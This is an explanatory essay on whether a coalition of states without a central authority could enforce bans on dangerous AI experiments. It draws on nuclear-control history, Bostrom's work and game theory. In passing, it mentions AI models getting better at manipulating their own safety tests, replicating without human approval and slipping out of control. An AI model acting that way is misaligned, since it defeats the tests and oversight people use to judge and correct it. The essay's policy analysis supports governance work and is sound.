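# Can an international coalition without a single controller enforce bans on dangerous AI experiments?

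## What would be banned, and who would enforce it?

Under an international ban on dangerous AI experiments, states would agree to forbid certain kinds of work on artificial intelligence. No such ban exists. People who want one fear that a few more years of unrestricted work could produce superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The harm would cross borders, and a ban in one country would do little good if laboratories moved to another.

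Much of the argument is about who would make states keep their commitments. One option is a central authority, which would either have the power to compel every state or be the only body legally allowed to run the dangerous experiments. The other is a coalition without a single controller, in which states enforce the ban by monitoring and punishing one another. Such a coalition may share an inspectorate, but it has no body that can compel its members.

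### The experiments

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers used to calculate what text comes next. Engineers call these numbers parameters and the process of setting them training. The developer starts with random values, shows the model a passage with the next word missing, and adjusts every parameter to make the right word slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write, translate and program. The developer then has it attempt tasks, such as repairing software, and adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

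Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip that many developers used in 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training the model would therefore take about 17,000 of these chips 100 days, and with cooling they would draw roughly as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, but developers have mostly used the extra speed for bigger runs. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future run could require $100 billion of capital, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London.

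Hardware on that scale is expensive and hard to hide, which explains the appeal of a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations that anyone may use to train one model. The European Union's AI Act already places extra safety duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under a ban, the threshold would be a ceiling instead. But a ceiling limits computation rather than danger itself, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A ceiling that keeps dangerous models out of reach this year may not do so in three years, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

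A threshold also doesn't cover what people do with the models they already have, and the worry there is that they will use them to automate AI research. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that researchers increasingly find their models helping them to build better models, faster and faster. Some people in the field see the beginnings of "recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI does more of the work of designing the next. A ban would stop a developer from handing that work, or at least all of it, over to machines. Such a ban is much harder to define than a limit on the number of operations. The same AI agents also write ordinary software, and a company can gradually move from using them as assistants to using them as researchers without taking any step that looks like an experiment to forbid.

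Some proposals go further and would forbid research that would make the ban impossible to check. For example, if someone published a method for training a powerful model on a few hundred ordinary computers in scattered buildings, inspectors could no longer detect such training by counting specialised chips in large data centres. Techniques that disguise a training run as routine computing would cause the same problem. This is probably the most awkward of the proposed prohibitions for an open society, because it applies to ideas and publications, and ideas can't be withdrawn once they have spread.

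Campaigners often speak of "red lines", which are not quite the same as bans on experiments. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines them as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. Mass surveillance would be a forbidden use, and self-replication without human approval would be a forbidden behaviour. The essay describes two difficulties with prohibiting behaviours. A rule has to be precise enough to test, which seems feasible for self-replication but much less so for "power-seeking". The developer also has to prove in advance that the system will never cross the line, which developers probably cannot do for current language models. A ban on experiments avoids the second difficulty, because an inspector can check whether a training run is too large without predicting how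 the finished model will behave. However, such a ban will also stop some harmless work.

### Three jobs

Keeping a ban involves setting the rule, detecting breaches and responding to them. Verification means gathering evidence on whether states are keeping the rule. Enforcement means acting to prevent, stop or punish a breach. People often call both "enforcement", but a coalition could verify well without acting on the evidence, and even a powerful world police force could fail to detect breaches.

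Each job can be central or shared.

| Job | Central form | Shared form |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | One body issues a limit that binds every state | States negotiate a limit, and each consents to it |
| Detecting a breach | One inspectorate visits sites in every country | Each state watches the others with its own satellites, sensors and spies |
| Responding to it | One body shuts the site down or punishes the state | Members decide for themselves whether to impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or use force |

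Real arrangements mix the two columns. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, inspects nuclear sites in well over a hundred countries but cannot itself force a state to stop. A coalition without a single controller could likewise have a headquarters, a budget, laboratories and inspectors, but it would have no body that could make an unwilling member comply.

The AI industry has its own version of the same three jobs. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for "pacing" the most advanced work, meaning slowing it until safety measures catch up. Leicht, in the piece with Singer, points out that the companies would first have to agree on whether pacing means a limit on what models can do, on computing power, or on how a company divides its resources between selling current models and building new ones. They would then need a way to assess compliance. Anthropic's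 CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested embedded evaluators, who are independent outsiders with access to a company's models, logs and internal messages. Finally, the government would have to turn the consensus into law so that nobody could defect.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, sees a gap in this scheme between rival powers. An evaluator inside an American company can reassure other American companies, but Beijing still cannot know whether another American laboratory has carried on in secret. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also proposes that the parties agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, an unusual jump in computing power, or models that get better at manipulating their own safety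 tests. When the signs appeared, specified work would slow or stop. A conditional rule is probably easier to sign, since it restricts nothing today. It may be harder to apply, because the parties would have to agree that the signs had appeared just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

### Who might break it

A member of the agreement may cheat, openly or in secret. Because it has accepted the rule and usually inspections too, the other members can invoke their rights under the agreement and withdraw the cheater's benefits, but it is hard to detect cheating in time.

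A non-party is a state that never joined or has left. It may run the banned experiment openly without breaking any promise. Members have no right to inspect it and can only offer inducements, refuse to trade or make threats. A would-be defector can often become a non-party instead, because most arms treaties let a member withdraw after a few months' notice.

A ban would also have to cover private groups. Chatham House observes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI. A treaty binds governments, so it can restrict a company only through the government of the country where the company works, and that government may lack the means to inspect it. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.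 A group can also rent computing power in another country. Leicht thinks that if a single major developer defected from an industry agreement to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as without the agreement.

Police and courts are the natural way to stop a private group from running banned experiments, and they work if the group's government wants them to. If the government quietly approves of the experiments, it is in effect defecting from the ban, though the other states may have trouble proving it.

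### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China matter most here because they lead the field by a wide margin. Their governments have begun to talk about AI risk, but they have not agreed to limit anything.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." The two sides had held a first session by late September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). President Xi was in Washington that week, and the two presidents finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit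 of talking*, 2026). They did agree on another round of talks in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's bulletin on the visit (*Urgent*, 2026).

Neither government was inclined to accept limits. China's foreign ministry had just dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", although Singer suspects that this reflects the state of relations with Washington more than a settled view. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two sides to use the November talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

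Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, and accounts of their discussion of AI differ. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should strengthen communication, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent then said on television that the two presidents had agreed on something more definite, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, considered this about the lowest bar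 imaginable.

None of these statements covers AI experiments. Bessent's is about the use of AI in war. The incident channel is useful, but it depends on states choosing to report, so it is a poor way to catch a state that is hiding something. The US and China have not done the first of the three jobs, setting a rule, so there is no breach to detect or respond to. The only hard restriction on computing power between them is one the US imposed on China. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

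There are some signs of progress below the summit level. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese government framework published in September lists loss of control among the risks of AI. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation. In the United States, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Singer, who mentions the statement, adds that the science of verification is still young and that nobody yet knows exactly what is technically possible.

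The United Nations has seen more enthusiasm but even less commitment. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 by more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations, asks governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, they have not reached one. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can overrule a state. World leaders called for safeguards at the General Assembly this September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions. Existing rules are mainly national or regional, and many are voluntary.

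Chatham House, in an assessment written before the September talks, judged enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and sees no reason to use one, while China cannot accept inspections that open its confidential models to outsiders. The institute expected serious cooperation only after a crisis, if at all. The talks have gone a little better than that forecast implied, but nothing in them contradicts its judgment about enforcement.

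### The two positions

There are two views on whether a ban would hold if states signed it, which is a separate question from whether they will sign.

Those who want a central authority argue that a coalition can punish a violation only after discovering it, and only if its members are then willing and still able to act. A single secret success in building superintelligence might give the violator a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer punish or resist. They conclude that somebody must have the power to stop the experiment before it is finished, even if the state concerned objects, and that promises among equals cannot provide that power.

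Those who favour a coalition answer that a ban can work if breaking it isn't worth the risk. Wagman wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the rule is the rational choice. Supporters argue that an experiment that needs thousands of scarce chips for months gives rivals with strong reasons to act the time to notice and the means to interfere. They also argue that neither the United States nor China would agree to create a body strong enough to compel them both, and that if such a body did exist, nobody could stop it from abusing its position.

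## Why think only a central authority can enforce a ban?

Thomas Hobbes argued for a central authority in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If one party to a deal has to act first, it has no assurance that the other will follow, because by then the other already has what it wanted. If nobody can compel the second party, the first puts itself at an enemy's mercy by keeping its word. Hobbes concluded that people need a common power strong enough to ensure that breaking a promise would leave them worse off than keeping it.

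Hobbes was explaining why individuals should obey a government, and he didn't ask kings to obey a power above them. He thought kings were always armed and watching one another, but that this was bearable because their subjects could still work and prosper behind the frontier. That exception makes sense only if frontiers offer some protection. After Hiroshima it was no longer clear that they did, and within a year the United States had proposed something close to a common power over atomic energy.

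### An owner instead of an inspector

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee turned to a board of consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that March. (The second name is that of David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.)

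The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to check compliance. They concluded unanimously that it would not provide security. Most of the steps to making a bomb are also steps to producing nuclear power, so a state could lawfully complete many of them before switching to weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposes an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries would keep the safer work, such as most research and running some power reactors, under licence.

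One reason for this was that inspectors would have clearer evidence of a violation. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore goes and what the state means to do with it. But when only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation whatever the owner says it is for, and nobody has to wait for proof of misuse. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light".

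This is probably the consultants' best argument for ownership, but a rule forbidding everybody to mine uranium would make every mine just as suspicious. They needed an owner rather than a ban because they wanted the world to have atomic power. A compute threshold for AI works like the ban. If nobody may train a model above the ceiling, inspectors don't need to ask what a larger model was for. But the chips stay legal because they also run ordinary services, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out what it is computing.

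The consultants put even more weight on rivalry. As long as countries run their own atomic plants, each has reason to fear that the others are cheating, and that fear gives it a reason to cheat too. Inspection might make matters worse. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. Every visit would imply that the host was acting in bad faith, and the consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

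Taking the plants out of national hands was meant to remove what states were competing over. That seems optimistic, because the United States and the Soviet Union would still have been rivals in everything else and could have competed for influence over the Authority.

The last argument was that an agency that only polices would soon know less than the people it polices, and its inspectors couldn't look for a method they had never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used vast amounts of power, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. An Authority that did its own research would hear early of a method that needed less space or power. It would also attract good scientists, who were unlikely to spend their careers auditing.

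The worry applies directly to AI, where methods also keep getting more efficient, but the remedy suits AI less well. In 1946 people feared that somebody would use a bomb, and a responsible owner could study bombs without using them. With superintelligence, people today also fear that the experiment itself will go wrong, and an international laboratory could lose control of a model just as a national one could.

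Sole ownership also depends on a workable line between dangerous and safe activities. The consultants' line relied partly on "denaturing", adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written with AI in mind, reports that other scientists criticised the idea almost at once and that it has not worked out. States later relied mainly on inspecting nationally owned plants, which succeeded more than the consultants thought possible, though some states built bombs anyway.

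### Who would have answered the danger signal?

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* requires any adequate plan to provide danger signals early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take action. So the Authority would own the plants and notice a breach, but states would respond to it.

Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*'s plan, the Authority would spread its plants around the world to keep a strategic balance. If a country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know what it intended and could seize the plants on theirs. The report says openly that the United States could use the warning to prepare for atomic war. One passage mentions preventive action by an international agency, but the consultants gave the agency no forces. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, they left this out deliberately because they did not want to propose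 terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, thought a ban without penalties was worthless. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences from possessing a bomb to operating a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto for states that broke their promises about atomic energy.

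His reason was speed. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, he said, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate. The scheme he was defending would itself give a future defector this head start, because the Authority would build plants in many countries.

Baruch's critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a nation broke the treaty, the others could take any action they felt necessary, including declaring war, whether or not the Security Council approved. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the issue was beside the point. UN delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

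The critics seem to be right. Removing the veto would have given a majority the legal right to punish a great power, but no new means of doing so. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would still have meant a war that the other members had to fight, so Baruch's system, though legally a central authority, would have worked in practice as a coalition.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The plan was to take effect in stages, in an order that favoured the United States. A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, would come early, while the Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end. Wallace complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections could have shown the Americans where to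 aim a preventive attack.

Soviet officials also doubted that the authority would be neutral. The United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to run any controlling body in practice. For a country in the minority, the veto was the main protection against a hostile coalition that claimed to act for the whole world.

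Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect, each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have given up their bombs with almost no assurance that anyone else was complying. That autumn, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov got Stalin's approval to add inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. In December, the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the proposals from going further.

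A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials were as reluctant to give up theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than one sufficient cause, and doubt that better diplomacy would have prevented it. They argue that any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

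Nobody created a central authority, so the episode isn't evidence of how well one would enforce a ban. It does show how hard it is for rivals to create one, though it is a single case, and the start of the Cold War was an especially bad time to try.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot fully police their own people or reliably solve the gravest problems between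 them, and many people and governments act largely from self-interest. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Some of the hypothetical technologies that Bostrom calls "black balls" would let one fanatic destroy a city. The one that matters most for a ban among states is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked, largely because it could not find all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom asks us to imagine that submarines had been easy to track, that a nuclear blast could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would then have destroyed the other side and survived more or less unharmed.

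A hypothetical example shows why this is so dangerous. Suppose a country loses 100 units if it suffers a first strike, 10 in fallout and lost trade if it launches one, and nothing if there is peace. If the chance that the rival will attack is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*, so striking first is better once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side knows this, so a small suspicion can grow into a war that neither wanted. But if the victim can hit back, the country that strikes first also loses about 100, so no amount of suspicion makes striking first attractive.

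In this scenario the attacker gains a decisive advantage, so a coalition cannot credibly threaten to punish it later. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of a technology that gives such an advantage. He also describes a related trap in a race to superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

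Bostrom then argues that halting technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Friendlier relations between governments would help a great deal, since rivals that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do wouldn't worry much about a safe first strike, but such relations are hard to arrange. Better domestic surveillance won't stop a state that wants to break the rule. That leaves strong global governance, by which he means the capacity to make states cooperate reliably on vital security questions even when they have powerful reasons to defect or never to sign. With that capacity, he says, the solution becomes trivial, because the governing institution can forbid the weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep a few weapons itself in case someone cheats.

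He also does not think it is safe to wait for the danger to become obvious. Negotiations can take decades, and the time between a clear warning and disaster may be much shorter. He points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated at any time and still managed only limited disarmament.

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such governance because he considers them well known. He acknowledges that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because no rival society would remain to show people a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall. The paper therefore gives one reason to want stronger global governance but does not recommend building a world state.

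### Does it have to be a world government?

Bostrom's requirement might be met without a central authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) coined the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, but so might a moral code that enforces itself. If enough people gave preferential treatment to others who followed the code, and could tell who was following it, everybody else would have a reason to adopt it, and the code might spread worldwide without anyone in charge.

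Bostrom's idea of a singleton is not far from a coalition without a single controller. He says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and he defines strong global governance in much the same way, by what it can do. On this reading, his claim that the world needs such governance to reliably solve its worst coordination problems is nearly true by definition. The definition doesn't settle whether a group of states could provide that governance. Bostrom plainly has doubts, because he blames the slow pace of nuclear disarmament on the lack of governance able to enforce a treaty and compel the parties to compromise. But that is a judgment about history, and other bans provide evidence on it.

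Bostrom is also looking for a general solution that would work for any black ball, including a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on dangerous AI experiments has to work for only one technology. He agrees that restricting materials is a great way to reduce some threats, but says it fails when the ingredients are everywhere. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, and the largest AI training runs need thousands of specialised chips. In both cases, a group of states might control the scarce input without governing anything else.

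It is unclear how long that would last. Bostrom warns against research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller factory makes a nuclear bomb easier to get. Progress in AI methods similarly reduces the need for specialised chips. If dangerous models ever stop needing them, the problem will be much more like that of the glass-and-battery bomb, and there will be a better case for something stronger than a coalition.

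In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the draft passes over the downsides of more governance. Scholars of government have long known that more of it brings both benefits and harms, so he argues that a paper that looks for new benefits in far-off scenarios should look for new harms there too. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and fears that people will do badly at comparing two unlikely catastrophes, one that more governance would prevent and one that it would cause. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

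Hanson also doubts the claim, common in the technology world at the time, that small groups are becoming more able to do great harm. He has seen no data that show such a trend. His doubt matters more for Bostrom's lone fanatics than for a contest between great powers, which have been able to destroy each other for decades. The point about one-sided scenarios is harder to answer. Someone who justifies a central authority by imagining a secret superintelligence project should also imagine the authority falling into the wrong hands, and Bostrom leaves that comparison to others. Hanson does support better governance, but he wants to improve it first, so that the world can have more of its benefits without the harms.

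### Where would the authority come from?

If states can't trust one another to keep a ban, it is hard to see how they could trust one another enough to create a body that rules them all. The treaty founding that body would also be a promise between states with no power above them, so they would face Hobbes's problem of who goes first before the authority existed to solve it. Under Baruch's stages, for example, the Soviet Union would have had to rely until the final stage on an American promise to hand over the bombs, because no authority would yet have been strong enough to collect them.

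Defenders of a central authority can reply that founding one takes a single act of cooperation, whereas a coalition must keep cooperating indefinitely. States might manage it once, perhaps after a great shock. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The reply has some force, but neither body could compel a great power, even though the world wars were among the largest shocks in history. With AI, the shock might also be the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent.

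The alternative is for one state to impose the arrangement. Bostrom accepts that a dominant superpower could stabilise the world this way, perhaps faster than a negotiation would. But that state would first need overwhelming power, and Bostrom notes that a form of global governance would then presumably already be in place. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not impose control by force. Today neither the United States nor China has that kind of lead over the other. The most likely way for one of them to get it may be to win the race to superintelligence that the ban is supposed to stop.

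States that create an authority by agreement would therefore have to do so gradually, as they would have under Baruch's plan. In the meantime, they would have to watch one another and punish any cheating themselves, so even supporters of a central authority need a coalition that can last for several years.

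## When can a group punish cheats without a ruler?

Hobbes thought that promises were only words unless a common power enforced them. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have found that two rivals can keep a promise without such a power if they expect to keep dealing with each other and can detect cheating quickly enough. The more there is to gain by cheating, the more quickly they must detect it.

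### A promise between two rivals

Suppose two states have banned a dangerous experiment. In each period of, say, three months, each state either keeps the ban or breaks it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If one secretly breaks it while the other keeps it, the one that breaks it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.

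If the two states face this choice once, both will cheat. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps the ban, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival cheats. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state ends up with 1 although each would get 3 if both kept the ban.

Repetition changes the result, because a state that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each state keeps the ban until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which neither keeps it again. In each period, a state receives R (3) for keeping the ban, T (5) for cheating unseen, or P (1) after the agreement collapses. Governments care less about the distant future, so each period counts only *d* times as much as the one before it. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods between the start of the cheating and its discovery.

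A state that always keeps the ban gets R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). A cheat gets T for L periods and P in every period after that, which adds up to

[T(1 − *d*ᴸ) + P*d*ᴸ] / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the ban is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − *d*ᴸ) + P*d*ᴸ, and this rearranges to

*d*ᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, then *d*⁶ is about 0.53 and *d*⁷ about 0.48, so the ban holds only if the other state discovers cheating within six periods. An honest state collects 30 points in all, while a cheat collects 28.7 if the other state takes six periods to find out and 30.9 if it takes seven.

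The limit depends heavily on the other numbers. If unseen cheating is worth 9 instead of 5, the rival has only two periods to discover it. If governments are less patient and *d* is 0.8, the rival has three. A harsher punishment allows more time. If the cheat loses 5 points a period after collapse instead of getting 1, the rival has fifteen periods. A coalition could make up for poor detection with heavier penalties, up to a point.

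### A prize that punishment cannot take back

All this assumes that the cheat stops benefiting once the others respond. That assumption fails if a secret project can produce a decisive advantage, so the coalition would have to stop the project before it succeeds.

A simple example that ignores delay shows how demanding this is. Suppose living under the ban is worth 3, a secret project that succeeds is worth 20, and one that the rivals stop is worth 1. If the rivals stop it with probability *q*, cheating is worth *q* + 20(1 − *q*) on average. Cheating is no better than complying only if *q* is at least 17/19, or about 89 per cent. If success is worth 100, the minimum rises to 98 per cent.

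A coalition must stop secret projects as well as detect them. If it detects 90 per cent of them in time, it would have to stop nearly all of those to reach 89 per cent overall. This is a strong argument for a central authority, but a central authority would have to meet the same 89 per cent standard, and it would also have to find the projects first.

A successful project might also end in disaster for the state that runs it. Suppose that one successful project in five ends in a loss of control that loses everyone, including the cheat, 100 points, and that the other four each gain the cheat 20 points. A project that nobody stops is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4 points on average. A state that believes this has no reason to cheat, even if it is certain nobody will catch it.

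| Chance of disaster, as the state sees it | Value of a project that nobody stops | How often the coalition must stop projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 89% |
| 5% | 14 | 85% |
| 10% | 8 | 71% |
| 20% | −4 | Never; cheating does not pay |

With these payoffs, a state needs no policing if it puts the chance of disaster above about 14 per cent. Its decision to cheat depends on its own estimate rather than the real risk, so the coalition needs enough policing to deter its most optimistic member, and it may not know which member that is. A government advised by the people running its secret project will probably hear a low estimate.

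Progress in AI safety could also make a ban less stable. If a state believes it has solved the problem of control, it again values success at 20 instead of −4 and becomes more tempted to cheat, whether or not its belief is correct. On the other hand, evidence of danger that persuades a rival government reduces the need for enforcement, which is a good reason to share such evidence.

The value of keeping the ban also depends on what each state believes about its rivals. A state that suspects its rival is close to success can no longer count on getting 3 by keeping the ban. Cheating, which had looked like a foolish gamble, may then begin to look like self-defence, as in Bostrom's example of the first strike.

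### False alarms

So far we have assumed that states make no mistakes about who is cheating. In practice, an ordinary data centre may look like a secret one, and an intelligence agency may trust a bad source. If one false alarm ends the agreement for ever, even two honest states will eventually lose it.

False alarms leave states with less to lose by cheating, because the agreement probably wasn't going to last anyway. If there is a chance *f* in each period that a false alarm ends the agreement, the future is worth less to everybody, and *d*(1 − *f*) replaces *d* in the condition above. With a 5 per cent chance, 0.9 becomes 0.855, and the rival must discover real cheating within four periods instead of six.

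One remedy is to punish for a limited time and then resume cooperating, as some price-fixing cartels have done with price wars. Another is to wait for better evidence, but that lengthens the detection lag. Neither works very well when the cheat's gain can't be reversed. The coalition may act too late if it waits, and it can't undo the bombing of a data centre if the report behind it was false.

### Who pays for the punishment?

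In the two-state game, the victim loses nothing by punishing its rival. Once the rival has stopped keeping the ban, the victim gets 1 if it breaks the ban too and 0 if it keeps it. With AI, though, this punishment would mean responding to a dangerous experiment by running another one. A coalition would much rather impose sanctions, cut off supplies or, as a last resort, use force, but all of these also harm the states that use them.

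With more than two states, each would prefer that others bear the burden of punishing a cheat. Suppose a cheat harms ten states by 5 points each, and an effective embargo would set the states imposing it back 12 points in total. The group would benefit from the embargo, but no single state would impose it alone, and each may hope that the others will go ahead without it. In laboratory experiments, many people do pay to punish cheats, but governments have to answer to voters and exporters. The problem is smaller if one member stands to lose far more than the rest. If China secretly broke an AI ban, the United States would have strong reason to act without waiting for anyone else, as would China if the United States broke it.

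Punishers may also be tempted to forgive. After the collapse in the example, both states get 1 a period, and both would get 3 if they agreed to start again. If the cheat foresees this, the threat of collapse won't deter it. One solution is to make the cheat accept a worse deal for a while before readmitting it, perhaps with stricter inspections and fewer chips, so that the punishers gain by insisting on the punishment.

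In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that no third party can enforce. One of his two models is a repeated game that allows only punishments the parties would not want to renegotiate away. In both models, when many countries share the resource, such treaties can achieve little more than having no treaty would.

A simple example, not Barrett's, shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 10 but benefits every country, itself included, by 3. If all 100 did it, each would gain 290. A treaty with four members gives each of them 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other three would lose by continuing (9 − 10), so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to stay. But in a treaty with five members, the other four will carry on if one leaves,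 so the leaver gets 12 instead of the 5 it got as a member. The treaty therefore shrinks to four countries out of 100.

If each country's cut instead benefits every country by only 0.11, the treaty needs 91 members to be worthwhile. That many may well join, but each gains just 0.01. The treaty can be this large because it achieves almost nothing. In the first case, a large treaty would achieve a great deal, but most countries stay out.

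*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough. An AI ban has an advantage because few states could run the most dangerous experiments. A second advantage is that a country that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence suffers along with everyone else, whereas a country that stays out of a pollution treaty still enjoys the cleaner air that others pay for. But the prospect of shared harm won't deter a country that doesn't believe in the danger.

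Barrett later argued, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions are an obvious tool for both, but he warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. States don't believe a threat if carrying it out would badly hurt the country making it.

### Do states only promise what is easy?

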